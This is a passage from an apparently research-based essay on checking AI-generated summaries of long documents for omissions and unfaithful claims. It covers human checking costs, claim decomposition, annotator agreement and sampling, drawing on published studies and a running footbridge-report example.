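Karkehabadi and colleagues tested a method that gives a summary an omission score for a chosen fact. They used 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained the fact, and the other was the same except that a rule had removed the fact or made it vague. The method's AUROC, the probability that it gives a summary without the fact a higher omission score than a summary with it, ranged from 0.764 to 0.825 across four language models. The best alternative method, which used a model to judge whether the summary entailed the fact, reached 0.640.

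Two controls suggest that the chosen fact was responsible. When the researchers used changes meant for other examples, AUROC fell to between 0.533 and 0.553, and deleting an unrelated passage did no better than guessing. But deleting the fact worked about as well as replacing it, so the carefully chosen replacements may not be necessary.

The method has trouble with paraphrase. Rewording a fact in the source can also make a summary less likely, especially if the summary copied the original words. To correct for this, Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the average effect of rewording from the effect of changing the fact. AUROC then fell to 0.591–0.624 on the 76 pairs with usable rewordings. The single-replacement version, the fairest comparison, had scored 0.713–0.779, so a good part of the original result came from shared wording rather than shared meaning. The method might therefore report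 an omission when an abstractive summary covers the fact in new words.

The test also provides little evidence about long sources. The researchers gave the language models only 3,500 characters of each transcript, about a page and a half, and made sure that the excerpt contained the fact. Nobody has shown that changing one number in a 200-page report would have a measurable effect on the likelihood of its summary. An automated check also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, although excluding them changed the results very little.

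Even if the method worked perfectly, it would show only whether a summary includes a given fact. Someone has to choose the fact first, and Karkehabadi and colleagues leave that choice outside the scope of their method. A person who already knows that the engineer recommended closing the footbridge can check the one-page summary for that recommendation. Automating this check is useful to a developer with thousands of summaries to test, but much less useful to someone with a single summary who doesn't know what is in the report.

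### Who decides what matters

All of these methods need a decision about salience, and they get it from different people or models.

| Method | Who decides what is salient | Who or what checks coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Nenkova and Passonneau | Several people, through the summaries they write | People |
| *HighRES* | Several people, by highlighting the source | People |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, with other models and people removing facts | People |
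| Farzi and colleagues | A model, then the lawyer | A model |
| Lin and colleagues | Clinicians, through their past summaries | A model |
| Karkehabadi and colleagues | Whoever picks the fact to test | The change in likelihood |

One can object that no such list is right for everyone, because what matters depends on why someone is reading. A lawyer for an injured pedestrian needs to know about the engineer's recommendation. An engineer at another council may care more about how the beam cracked, and a finance officer about what the repairs cost. A one-page summary can't include everything all three need, so each could fairly complain that it omits something important.

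The evidence gives this objection some support. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) notes that people who rate importance directly can disagree widely, because they have different background knowledge and different ideas of what importance means. Training in the same profession doesn't remove the problem. The two clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's suggestions disagreed on 28 percent of them. They usually rejected a suggestion because the information wasn't important enough, rather than because the summary already included it.

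People disagree about which facts a summary should include. The Pyramid method uses this disagreement by weighting each fact according to how many people include it in their summaries. Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown defend the method in *The Pyramid Method* because summaries with different content can be equally good. Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026), in *Not Worth Mentioning?*, apply the same idea to individual statements in a text and grade each one by how many summaries mention it. This works well for a general reader. It may not work at all for a finance officer, because the cost of repairs could be essential to them but get a low weight if the people who wrote the summaries had no interest in budgets.

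Lin and colleagues train OmitEHR on summaries that clinicians wrote for the same purpose. That makes sense for discharge summaries, which have a fairly stable purpose and millions of past examples, but an inquiry into a footbridge collapse has no comparable archive. A model trained this way also learns the writers' habits. If clinicians have tended to leave out patients' living conditions, OmitEHR will tend to rank sentences on that subject low, even where they matter. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians' summaries may not contain everything important, and they suggest adapting the system to the reader's specialty and clinical question.

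The objection also has limits, because in 24 of the 25 hospital stays both clinicians confirmed at least one of the same omissions, despite their many disagreements. People may well agree about the most important facts and differ mainly about less important ones. For example, a summary of an inquiry into a collapse would be inadequate for almost any reader if it left out the cause.

*Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that models don't reliably report which information they prioritise, which makes it harder for readers to correct those priorities. The researchers had 13 models summarise the same texts in 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. They reasoned that a model drops the least important information first, so the shortest summaries show what it prioritises most. When they asked models to rate the importance of different kinds of information,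 the ratings didn't match what the models had kept. The models' choices also didn't closely match those of 18 experts. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at describing their priorities.

The same study found that models made similar choices, even when they came from different companies. Comparing two AI summaries of the same report is therefore of limited use. A fact that appears in only one of them is worth checking, but two models with similar priorities may both leave out the engineer's recommendation.

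A reader can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding what matters before reading the summary. The lawyer could write down four or five questions, such as who knew about the damage and what they advised, and look in the summary for the answers. If an answer is missing, the lawyer can search the report for that point. But this method only finds omissions on points the reader thought to ask about. If the report also says that a second bridge has the same fault, and the summary leaves this out, questions about the first bridge won't reveal the omission.

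## How the cost of checking grows with the length of the source

Someone who checks a summary spends time reading the source and more time judging each claim. As an illustration, suppose the source has $L$ words, the checker reads $r$ words a minute, and the summary makes $n$ claims that take $c$ minutes each to judge. The total time is

$$T = \frac{L}{r} + nc$$

A one-page summary makes about as many claims whether its source has 20 pages or 200. A longer source therefore adds reading time but few claims to check, so reading takes up a growing share of the checker's time.

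In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults reading silently in English average 238 words a minute for non-fiction and 260 for fiction. A checker may well be slower, because they have to pay closer attention to details they will judge. The story readers in *SQuALITY* read only about 150 words a minute.

### What it would cost to check a summary of a novel

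The books in *FABLES* averaged 121,467 tokens, or about 91,000 words if a token is three quarters of a word. Nearly all are novels, so the fiction reading rate fits best. At that rate, a book takes 5.8 hours to read. It would take 6.4 hours at the non-fiction rate and about ten hours at the pace of the *SQuALITY* readers.

Kim and colleagues paid each reader $200 to judge five summaries of a book. The work took about 11 hours on average, with a standard deviation of more than six hours. That is 2.2 hours and $40 per summary. Each summary had about 24 claims, so readers spent an average of 5.4 minutes per claim, including the time they took to explain their verdicts, copy out quotations and comment on the summary as a whole.

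The table compares a *FABLES* book with one of the *SQuALITY* stories, which average 5,194 words. The first two rows assume that checking a claim takes 41 seconds, as Krishna and colleagues measured on such stories. The last row uses the actual pace of the *FABLES* readers.

| Source | Reading | Judging 24 claims | Total | Share spent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, 41 seconds per claim | 20 minutes | 17 minutes | 37 minutes | 54% |
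| Book, 41 seconds per claim | 5.8 hours | 17 minutes | 6.1 hours | 95% |
| Book, 5.4 minutes per claim | 5.8 hours | 2.2 hours | 8.0 hours | 73% |

Kim and colleagues avoided paying for reading time by hiring people who had already read the books. Their payment works out to $18 an hour. At that rate, reading would have added about $106 per book, or $2,800 to a study that cost $5,200. Each book had five summaries, and one reading would have been enough to judge them all. With only one summary per book, the reading would have cost more than twice as much as the judging.

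### Checkers get faster as they go

The 41 seconds come from a test in which Krishna and colleagues planted errors in human-written summaries. They changed 50 short units, mostly clauses, by swapping a name or adding a negation, and mixed them with 50 unchanged ones. Annotators decided whether the story supported each unit. Without highlighted passages to guide them, they were right 93 percent of the time and took a median of 41.4 seconds per unit.

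Over the first five units of a summary, the median was 115.6 seconds. Krishna and colleagues attribute the difference to learning. Annotators became much faster after about the first fifth of a summary, once they knew the story better. Someone who judges only five claims works at the slower speed throughout, so checking a small sample reduces the time by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of claims.

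These medians probably leave out some of the reading time. If an annotator read the whole story before giving a first verdict, only one of the first five times would be very long, and the median would hardly change. Checking a clause in a story the checker has never seen therefore probably takes longer than 41 seconds in full.

A claim about a book took eight times as long to check as a claim about a story, but the tasks also differed. The *FABLES* readers had to explain their answers and find quotations, while Krishna and colleagues' annotators only had to answer yes or no. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference in time was due to length and how much to the extra work.

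Researchers often find human checking too expensive even for sources much shorter than a book. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on summaries of at least 150 words, published between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 101 included no human evaluation and another 17 included it only for short summaries, so 73 percent had no human evaluation of long ones. In 20 papers, researchers complained that such evaluation was slow, difficult or expensive, and in 13 they said it needed experts. Yet the longest sources in the datasets were government reports averaging 7,551 words, which take about half an hour to read.

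### Searching instead of reading

Many checkers won't read the whole source, but will search it for a word from the claim and look at the results. In *VeriFact* (2025), clinicians judged claims about patients this way. They saw one claim at a time, without the summary it came from, and could search a PDF of the patient's notes, much as doctors search records at work.

Searching the source instead of reading it all removes the reading term from the formula, but makes the time per claim depend on the source's length. Suppose the 200-page footbridge report has 80,000 words and would take 5.6 hours to read. Suppose also that a typical search word appears 40 times, and the checker needs 15 seconds to read each result in context. If one result supports the claim and it could be anywhere in the list, the checker will look at about 20 results before finding it, which takes five minutes. In a report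 twice as long, the same word would appear about 80 times and the search would take ten minutes.

An unsupported claim takes longer to check than a supported one because the checker never finds a passage that confirms it and so has to read every search result. Reading all 40 results takes ten minutes, and a checker who searches for four different words spends 40 minutes and finds nothing. In a summary with 18 supported claims and two unsupported ones, the supported claims would take 90 minutes in total and the unsupported ones would take 80. A claim that the report contradicts takes less time than an unsupported one, provided one of the searches leads to the contradiction.

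Krishna and colleagues' annotators said they had to search the source thoroughly before they could confidently mark a unit of the summary as incorrect. Searching worked well for names but less well for emotions and words with synonyms. Nearly all of the annotators thought they needed to read the whole document first, and one who had started by skimming decided that reading everything was easier.

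A checker who is short of time will tend to give up on the claims most likely to be false. If they accept every claim they haven't refuted, they will let those false claims through. If they instead reject every claim they can't find in the source, they will also reject some true ones, especially those that reword or combine what the source says.

Searching can still be much quicker than reading. At five minutes per claim, the checker could look up 67 claims in the time it takes to read the footbridge report. That number would be the same for a report twice as long, because reading and searching would both take twice the time. But a search can't settle claims about the report as a whole, and it seldom reveals an omission.

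### Measured times in medicine

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, timed three clinicians, all co-authors, as they reviewed AI summaries of hospital notes and doctor-patient conversations. The clinicians read the source and the summary, highlighted important sentences that the summary had left out, and edited the summary. Without assistance, a review took 11.4 minutes on average, or 8.4 seconds per source sentence. A 15-word sentence takes about four seconds to read at Brysbaert's non-fiction rate, so the clinicians may have spent only about half their time reading.

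At 8.4 seconds per sentence, checking a source as long as the hospital-stay records used for OmitEHR, about 580 sentences, would take 81 minutes. Even at that pace, the clinicians' checks were incomplete. On average, the three clinicians highlighted only half of the omissions that GPT-5 had identified in the same documents, and one highlighted a fifth.

In other reviews, the clinicians used software that marked doubtful sentences in the summary and possible omissions in the source. These reviews took 11.3 minutes, almost exactly as long as those without the software. The share of omissions brought to the clinicians' attention rose from 50 to 79 percent, counting both those they highlighted themselves and those the software marked.

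Bedi and colleagues also calculated how much of a source a clinician would have to look at if the software left at most 15 percent of the omissions unmarked on average. The table shows the results for five kinds of source.

| Source | Sentences in source | Source length relative to summary | Sentences to look at | Share of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray findings | 8 | 1.6 times | 2 | 26% |
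| Doctor–patient conversations | 52 | 1.8 times | 15 | 29% |
| Notes from a hospital stay | 115 | 6.7 times | 71 | 62% |
| Biomedical articles | 169 | 12.9 times | 122 | 72% |
| Multiple notes for a discharge summary | 359 | 10.0 times | 236 | 66% |

The sources in the last row are about seven times as long as the conversations, but the clinician would have to look at more than 15 times as many sentences. Length is only part of the reason. The biomedical articles are less than half as long as the sources in the last row, and GPT-5 labelled fewer of their sentences as omissions (44 percent compared with 61 percent). Yet the clinician would have to look at a larger share of the sentences in the articles. Bedi and colleagues suggest that much depends on how well the software can tell omitted material from the rest. All the summaries in the table came from Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, but using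 GPT-5 instead only lowered the share the clinician would have to look at from 62 to 58 percent for notes from a hospital stay.

Accurate drafts don't necessarily shorten the work either. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8 percent of the content. But they reported no significant time savings, because they were responsible for the result and still had to verify all of it. The researchers call this an "accountability paradox". The finding rests on a few physicians' impressions, but it matches what the formula predicts, since a checker who doesn't know where the errors are has to judge the correct claims too.

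### When a summary still saves time

A person who reads the whole source to check its summary saves no time. Checking the summary of a *FABLES* book this way would take 8.0 hours, compared with 5.8 hours to read the novel. A summary can save time only if someone else does the reading, the checker has already read the source, or a partial check is good enough.

Checking a summary can save time overall when several people use it. Suppose one person spends 8.0 hours checking a summary and others then read it in two minutes each instead of reading the book. With two such readers, the total is 8.1 hours, compared with 11.7 if both had read the book. With ten, it is 8.3 hours compared with 58. Krishna and colleagues saved time in a similar way by asking people to read a biomedical article once and rate three summaries of it. They suggested 15 minutes for reading the article, five for each summary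 and five for a final comparison. Rating three summaries would therefore take 35 minutes, while rating a single one would take 20.

Readers can share a check only if they all read the same summary. If ten colleagues each ask a chatbot to summarise a report, they will get ten different summaries, and they can learn little about the other nine by checking one. Readers with different needs, such as a lawyer and a finance officer, can share a check of faithfulness, but each has to look for omissions separately.

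A checker who already knows the source, such as a lawyer who took the deposition or a secretary who sat through the meeting, only has to judge the summary's claims. They don't need the summary themselves, so an AI draft only saves them the work of writing one for other people, and checking a draft isn't always quicker than writing. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a small randomised trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen physicians wrote a discharge summary and then a referral for each of six simulated patients. Some started from scratch, and the others edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

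Physicians with AI drafts spent 59 seconds less on discharge summaries and 53 seconds more on referrals. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to rule out either a saving of two and a half minutes per discharge summary or no saving. Still, the direction of the results is plausible. Writing from scratch took about seven minutes for a discharge summary and about three for a referral. The physicians had already worked through the patient's record by the time they reached the referral, so a draft could save little writing time, but they still had to check it.

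A summary also saves time when only a few of its claims matter. If the lawyer needs just three claims from the footbridge summary, looking them up at five minutes each takes 15 minutes instead of most of a working day. The 2025 pilot study *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested a similar situation. Its summaries answered set questions about patients with heart failure and linked the key details to the records. Physicians who relied on them often reviewed a patient's chart faster, with no loss of accuracy. The lawyer saves less time if one of the three claims is unsupported, because checking it could take 40 minutes, and saves none if one of them concerns the whole report.

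Finally, some errors cost less than the check that would catch them. If a claim has a probability $p$ of being false, relying on it when it is false would cost $K$ minutes, and checking it takes $c$ minutes, then the check is worth making when

$$pK > c$$

If a check always catches the error, it is worth making when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the time it takes. Readers called 2 percent of the claims in Claude 3 Opus's summaries unfaithful. At that rate, a five-minute check is worthwhile only if $K$, the loss from relying on a false claim, exceeds 250 minutes. At Mixtral's 11 percent, the threshold is about 45 minutes. Someone deciding whether to read a novel would lose far less than that if the summary put a party at the wrong house. A lawyer who advises a client based on a false claim could lose far more, so even a 40-minute search may be worthwhile.

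## Splitting a summary into claims and judging each one

Any estimate of how long a check takes depends on the number of claims in the summary, but a summary is continuous prose, and someone has to divide it first. A full check by claim decomposition has four steps:

1. Split the summary into short statements.
2. Reword each statement so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
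3. Decide whether the source supports each statement.
4. Combine the verdicts.

Suppose the summary of the footbridge report says, "The council's engineer inspected the bridge in March and recommended closing it, which the council did in April." Suppose too that the bridge was still open when it collapsed. The sentence yields three claims:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The council's engineer inspected the footbridge in March. | 1 (faithful) |
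| The council's engineer recommended closing the footbridge. | 1 (faithful) |
| The council closed the footbridge in April. | 0 (unfaithful) |

Krishna and colleagues score a summary by the share of its units that an annotator judges faithful:

$$F = \frac{v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of units in the summary, and each $v$ is the verdict on one unit, 1 for faithful and 0 for unfaithful. The example scores two thirds, or 0.67. A model's score is the average of its summaries' scores.

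A stricter score takes the lowest verdict instead of the average, so one false claim makes the whole summary unfaithful. This follows directly from the definition of faithfulness, but it is a poor way to compare models on long summaries, because at least 125 of the 130 summaries in *FABLES* would score 0, whichever model wrote them. Someone relying on the summary needs the separate verdicts more than either score, because they show that the mistake is the closure in April.

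Researchers split summaries in different ways. Krishna and colleagues found that whole sentences held too much information, so they cut them at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. They didn't split further because judging every name and number separately would have cost too much. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 do the splitting and told it to name people instead of using pronouns, and to include the time, place and cause where possible. Splitting all 130 summaries cost about $8, a tiny fraction of what they paid readers to judge the claims.

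### Judging clauses instead of whole summaries

Krishna and colleagues' survey found 44 papers in which people evaluated long summaries. Evaluators judged the summary as a whole in 37 of them and judged smaller units in only six. To find out whether this matters, Krishna and colleagues compared the two approaches on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. People wrote some of the summaries, and models that are now obsolete wrote the rest. Three annotators rated each summary as a whole, and three gave a yes-or-no verdict on each of its units.

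The table shows the standard deviation of annotators' scores for the same summary, on a 100-point scale. For the last kind of summary, the researchers stopped the models from copying six consecutive words from the article.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, copying limited | 11.7 | 9.3 |
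| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

One likely reason for the improvement is that raters who judge each clause yes or no don't have to decide how much an error should lower a score. The raters of the stories had to give each whole summary a number from 1 to 100, with no defined way to convert errors into points. Two people who notice the same errors may still disagree about how many points to deduct for each one.

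But the experiment changed more than the size of the unit. For the stories, the whole-summary ratings came from Wang and colleagues' earlier study, so different people gave the two sets of judgements. Averaging many small judgements also reduces the spread between annotators' scores by itself. If two annotators each reject two of 20 units, with no overlap, both give the summary 90 points, so the spread is zero even though they don't agree on a single error. That disagreement matters little for ranking models but is a problem for anyone who wants to correct the summary.

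Agreement on individual units is a better test of whether people find the same errors. In Krishna and colleagues' later experiment with planted errors, this agreement was 0.71 on Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance and works for more than two people. Planted errors such as swapped names and added negations are probably easier to agree on than a model's own mistakes.

Whole-summary ratings still have some value. For the stories, and for the biomedical articles with copying limited, they ranked the human writers and the models in the same order as claim-by-claim judgments did. Much of the noise therefore cancels out with enough ratings, but not for a reader relying on one opinion of one summary.

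### When people give a single verdict

A person who gives one verdict on a whole summary may pass it because most of it is right. In *Averaging Bias*, Huajian Zhang, Yiyang Feng and Jiawei Zhou looked for this tendency in four benchmarks that give each text a single label, faithful or unfaithful. The benchmarks don't label individual sentences, so five fairly small open models judged each sentence against the source, scoring it 1 if faithful and 0 if not. The researchers then combined the scores by taking either the minimum or the average. If one of three sentences is judged unfaithful, the minimum is 0 and the average is 0.67.

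They then measured whether the minimum or the average followed the benchmark labels more closely, using Pearson correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. If annotators apply the strict rule and the models make no mistakes, only the minimum matches the labels perfectly. So if the average matches at least as well, the annotators probably weren't applying the strict rule. The argument fails if the models make too many mistakes, because one mistaken 0 makes the minimum 0 but lowers the average only a little.

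For each benchmark, an annotator also reviewed up to 25 texts labelled faithful in which all five models had rejected the same sentence or sentences. The last column shows how many of these sentences the annotator found unfaithful.

| Benchmark | Average sentences per text | Models for which the average matched better | "Faithful" texts flagged by all five models | Flagged sentences confirmed as errors |
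|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 3.3 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 2.1 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 8.5 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 3.6 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm, the gap between the average and the minimum was small. With the largest model, for example, the correlation on AggreFact-CNN was 0.41 for the average and 0.39 for the minimum. But a small gap doesn't show that the annotators were strict, because in a simulation of AggreFact-CNN with a perfect judge, the gap was only 0.03 even when 60 percent of the labels followed an averaging rule.

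The two benchmarks with the clearest results are the least informative about how people judge summaries. AggreFact-Other consists mostly of answers to questions and similar texts, and more than half of the sentences sampled from it were too unclear or fragmentary for the annotator to judge. In HaluEval, the "faithful" texts are original reference summaries and the "unfaithful" ones are versions with hallucinations added, so the labels don't record how a reader weighed the errors.

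The models' mistakes are also a problem on AggreFact-CNN, where the argument holds only if the models misjudge fewer than 17.5 percent of sentences. The measured rates were 12 to 16 percent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou write that the 95 percent confidence intervals stay below 17.5 percent, but the intervals in their appendix have upper bounds of 22 to 26 percent.

Most of the texts are also much shorter than a summary of a book or a long report. Only DiverSumm, whose summaries of government reports average 15 sentences, comes close to that length, and its results are mixed. So we can't tell whether the bias is stronger or weaker in a one-page summary.

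Even when people accepted a faulty summary, they may have missed the error. Someone who overlooks each error half the time will pass half of the summaries with one error and an eighth of those with three. In the data, this would look much like deliberately forgiving small mistakes.

Another test used sentences that people had judged one at a time, including those from Tang and colleagues' interviews and meetings. A model split each sentence into about five smaller claims, and the average of the claim scores again matched the human verdict better than the minimum did, for all five judges. All five models rejected at least one small claim in 13.9 percent of the sentences that Tang and colleagues' linguists had accepted. A manual review of ten such cases confirmed four errors. In one, the summary cited Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and in another it presented a proposal for a housing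 site as a settled decision. The other six flags were wrong, so faulty splitting or judging could explain part of the correlation. But the four real errors show that careful readers can miss a mistake even when they judge a single sentence.

### How different ways of judging find different errors

Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024), in *STORYSUMM*, tested how much careful annotators overlook. They collected 96 model-written summaries of short stories from Reddit. The stories averaged only 767 words, so everyone could read them in full. The researchers then had people judge the summaries in three ways:

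- Three freelancers judged each sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they reached a verdict.
- GPT-4 listed possible errors in each summary, and three other freelancers considered the list before judging the summary as a whole.

Subbiah and colleagues removed false alarms from the GPT-4 method, then merged the results. They found that 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful.

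| Method | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Found by this method alone | Faithful summaries flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 2 | 0 |
| Researchers, whole summary | 43 | 4 | 0 |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 6 | 15 |

The two zeros in the last column should be read with some caution because the researchers accepted every error those two methods found. Even so, no method found all the unfaithful summaries. Under the sentence-by-sentence verdicts, 63.5 percent of the summaries were faithful, but only 37.5 percent were after merging.

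The freelancers who judged summaries sentence by sentence agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.85, yet they passed 25 unfaithful summaries. High agreement, which Krishna and colleagues also aimed for, can mean that everyone catches the obvious errors and misses the same subtle ones. In one summary, a man trades a gold coin for 15 silver ones, but in the source he gets three. In another, a murderer prepares a meal for his victim, but in the source he has set only one plate and the meal is her heart.

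These results don't show that judging whole summaries works better than judging sentences. The researchers had more experience than the freelancers and could discuss difficult cases. They needed to, since all three researchers initially agreed on only 46 percent of the summaries. The rule for the three freelancers also discarded any error that only one of them noticed. Results also depend heavily on who does the judging. In an earlier trial, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, called 97 percent of the summaries faithful, while freelancers from Upwork called 64 percent faithful.

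GPT-4's suggestions helped freelancers find more errors but also led them to see errors that weren't there. In one story, a woman curses a man through his child. GPT-4 flagged the summary for calling the child a victim of the curse, and the freelancers agreed, although the child says in the story that the woman cursed her to this life. Someone who asks a model for possible errors should check each suggestion against the source before correcting anything.

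### Errors introduced by splitting

If a false detail in a summary is left off the list of claims, it won't be checked. Kim and colleagues compared 100 claims that GPT-4 had extracted with the original summaries and found nothing extra or incorrect. They also checked 20 summaries for missing content. GPT-4 had skipped 3.8 percent of the 371 sentences in these summaries, mostly generic remarks about the story. It also dropped a few minor details, such as a village's misunderstanding of a healer's abilities. These omissions seem harmless.

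The claims that Kim and colleagues print for *Divine Rivals* also contain a few mistakes. In GPT-4's summary, Iris types letters intended for her brother, and Roman receives them and replies anonymously, but the claim is that she uses the typewriter "to send letters to Roman Kitt". In Claude 3 Opus's summary, the two fall in love without realising they are writing to each other. The claim adds the word "initially", which makes it easier to accept because Roman later turns out to have known. One item from Mixtral's summary, "Dacre, the god of the Underlings", isn't a statement.

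*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), also from *VeriTrail*'s developers, compares four splitting methods, including their own, Claimify, on 396 chatbot answers. GPT-4o did the splitting for all four and most of the scoring, with people checking samples. The table shows the share of claims that followed from the original text and the share of the text's verifiable details that the claims covered.

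| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Details covered |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore produced almost no incorrect claims but missed much of the text. DnD covered the most text, but about one in nine of its claims included something that wasn't in the original. If a checker rejects such a claim, it counts an error made in splitting against the summary.

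Some sentences have no single correct split. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things, or that each did one. Claimify leaves out such a sentence if the context doesn't settle its meaning, even if other parts are clear. For someone checking a summary, flagging the sentence would be better, since an ambiguous statement can mislead a reader as much as a false one.

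Claims can also lose context they need. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the claim that John Smith supports government regulations, taken from a sentence about his views in a podcast on electric vehicles. A checker might find that he opposes regulation of something else and reject the claim. When they restored the missing context and checked the claims again using web searches, the verdict changed for 11.5 to 13.5 percent of claims, depending on the method and the search engine. A long source poses a similar risk because it may, like an inquiry report, record the same person's views on many subjects.

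Short claims are more likely to lose context, but there is no obvious point at which to stop splitting. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as one that can't be divided without losing meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can become two claims about bans, and eventually the claim that California exists. Further splitting can also change the score. If the first footbridge claim becomes three (the council has an engineer, the engineer inspected the footbridge, and the inspection took place in March), the sentence has five claims, one of them false. Its score rises from 0.67 to 0.8, although the summary hasn't changed.

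Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that an automatic checker tended to accept statements with several parts when it had evidence for only some of the parts. *QuanTemp* (2024), a benchmark of claims about numbers, gives examples of wrong verdicts from splitting too much and from splitting too little, though splitting improved the results overall.

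Splitting errors may have little effect on average scores. *VetScore* (2026) describes a manual review of 120 split passages from answers to veterinary questions. Eleven had problems, including five with a slightly changed meaning and three that needed further splitting. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 across all 120. But a small average effect matters little to a reader who relies on one claim if splitting changed that claim's meaning.

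The benefit of very fine splitting is also uncertain, at least for automatic checkers. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims into two to four smaller facts made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy and had mixed effects on other checkers, at two to four times the cost. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) offers a partial explanation, finding that splitting helped when each small claim came with its own evidence, but could make no difference or even make results worse when the evidence was only roughly matched to the original claim. A person who has to search a 200-page report for evidence on each small claim faces a similar difficulty.

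### What a list of claims leaves out

Even a perfect split removes the connections between claims. One summary in *STORYSUMM* says that a gay man turns down a goddess and calls her a Karen. In the story, one man turns her down and his husband calls her a Karen. Someone could split the sentence into "A gay man turned down the goddess" and "A gay man called the goddess a Karen". The story supports both claims, so judging them separately would miss the error. Only the freelancers working with GPT-4's suggestions had caught it.

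Splitting a summary into claims can also remove the reasons it gives. In Claude 3 Opus's summary of *Divine Rivals*, Iris becomes a war correspondent to find her brother. GPT-4 reduced this to the claim that she decides to become one after not hearing from him for months. A reader who knew she had another motive could accept that claim and never see the summary's faulty explanation.

Judging claims one at a time can also miss events told in the wrong order, as in some *FABLES* summaries, and misplaced emphasis. If the footbridge summary made ten correct claims, nine about the handrail and one about the cracked beam that caused the collapse, it would score 100 percent. Kim and colleagues' readers could point out such problems in their general comments. One objected that a summary gave space to a guest house manager whom the heroine speaks to only a couple of times.

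Finally, the score treats every claim as equally important. If a summary of the footbridge report has 20 claims and one is false, it scores 95 percent whether the mistake is the colour of the handrail or the cause of the collapse. A weighted score would count serious errors more heavily:

$$F_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{w_1 v_1 + w_2 v_2 + \dots + w_n v_n}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

Here each $w$ is the importance of one claim. If the cause of the collapse has a weight of 10 and each of the other 19 claims has a weight of 1, a mistake about the cause lowers the score to 66 percent, while a mistake about the handrail lowers it to 97 percent. Krishna and colleagues consider weighting promising, especially in medicine, where some details of a trial are critical. They didn't use it because importance is hard to define consistently across subjects and depends on what each reader needs.

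## Checking only a sample of the claims

A checker who has split a summary into claims can judge only some of them, which Krishna and colleagues call partial annotation. They tested this on verdicts they had already collected from three annotators, who had each judged every unit of a summary. They drew a random fraction of each annotator's verdicts, from 10 to 90 percent, and compared the resulting scores with those from all the verdicts. Each annotator's selection was different, because in early trials this had been more accurate than using the same units for all three.

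To compare the scores, they used Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings of the same items agree. If $C$ pairs of summaries are in the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs are in the opposite order, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. When only half the units were checked, tau was between 0.78 and 0.89, so roughly nine in ten pairs kept their order.

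Annotators disagreed more when they judged only a sample of the units. The standard deviation between them rose by 30 to 40 percent, which would take the average from 7.8 points to between 10 and 11, still below the 14.0 for ratings of whole summaries. Sampled verdicts on stories varied less than whole-summary ratings at every sampling fraction, but those on biomedical articles varied more when annotators judged 30 percent of the units or fewer.

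The test makes sampling look somewhat better than it would be for one person. Three annotators who each judge a different random half leave only about an eighth of the units unjudged, while someone working alone leaves half. The sampled verdicts were also part of the full scores, so the sampled and full scores were bound to agree to some extent. The annotators had also judged every unit, so they knew the source better than someone who stops halfway.

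### Comparing many summaries and clearing one

Sampling suits comparisons between models because chance errors average out over many summaries. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), people judged only one random sentence per summary. If a model gets 10 percent of its sentences wrong, an estimate made this way from 200 summaries would typically be off by about two percentage points. But only one sentence in each summary is checked, so the others could still contain errors.

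Someone relying on a single summary wants to know whether that summary contains an error. If it has $n$ claims, $f$ of them false, and the checker judges $b$ at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

$$q = \frac{\binom{n-f}{b}}{\binom{n}{b}}$$

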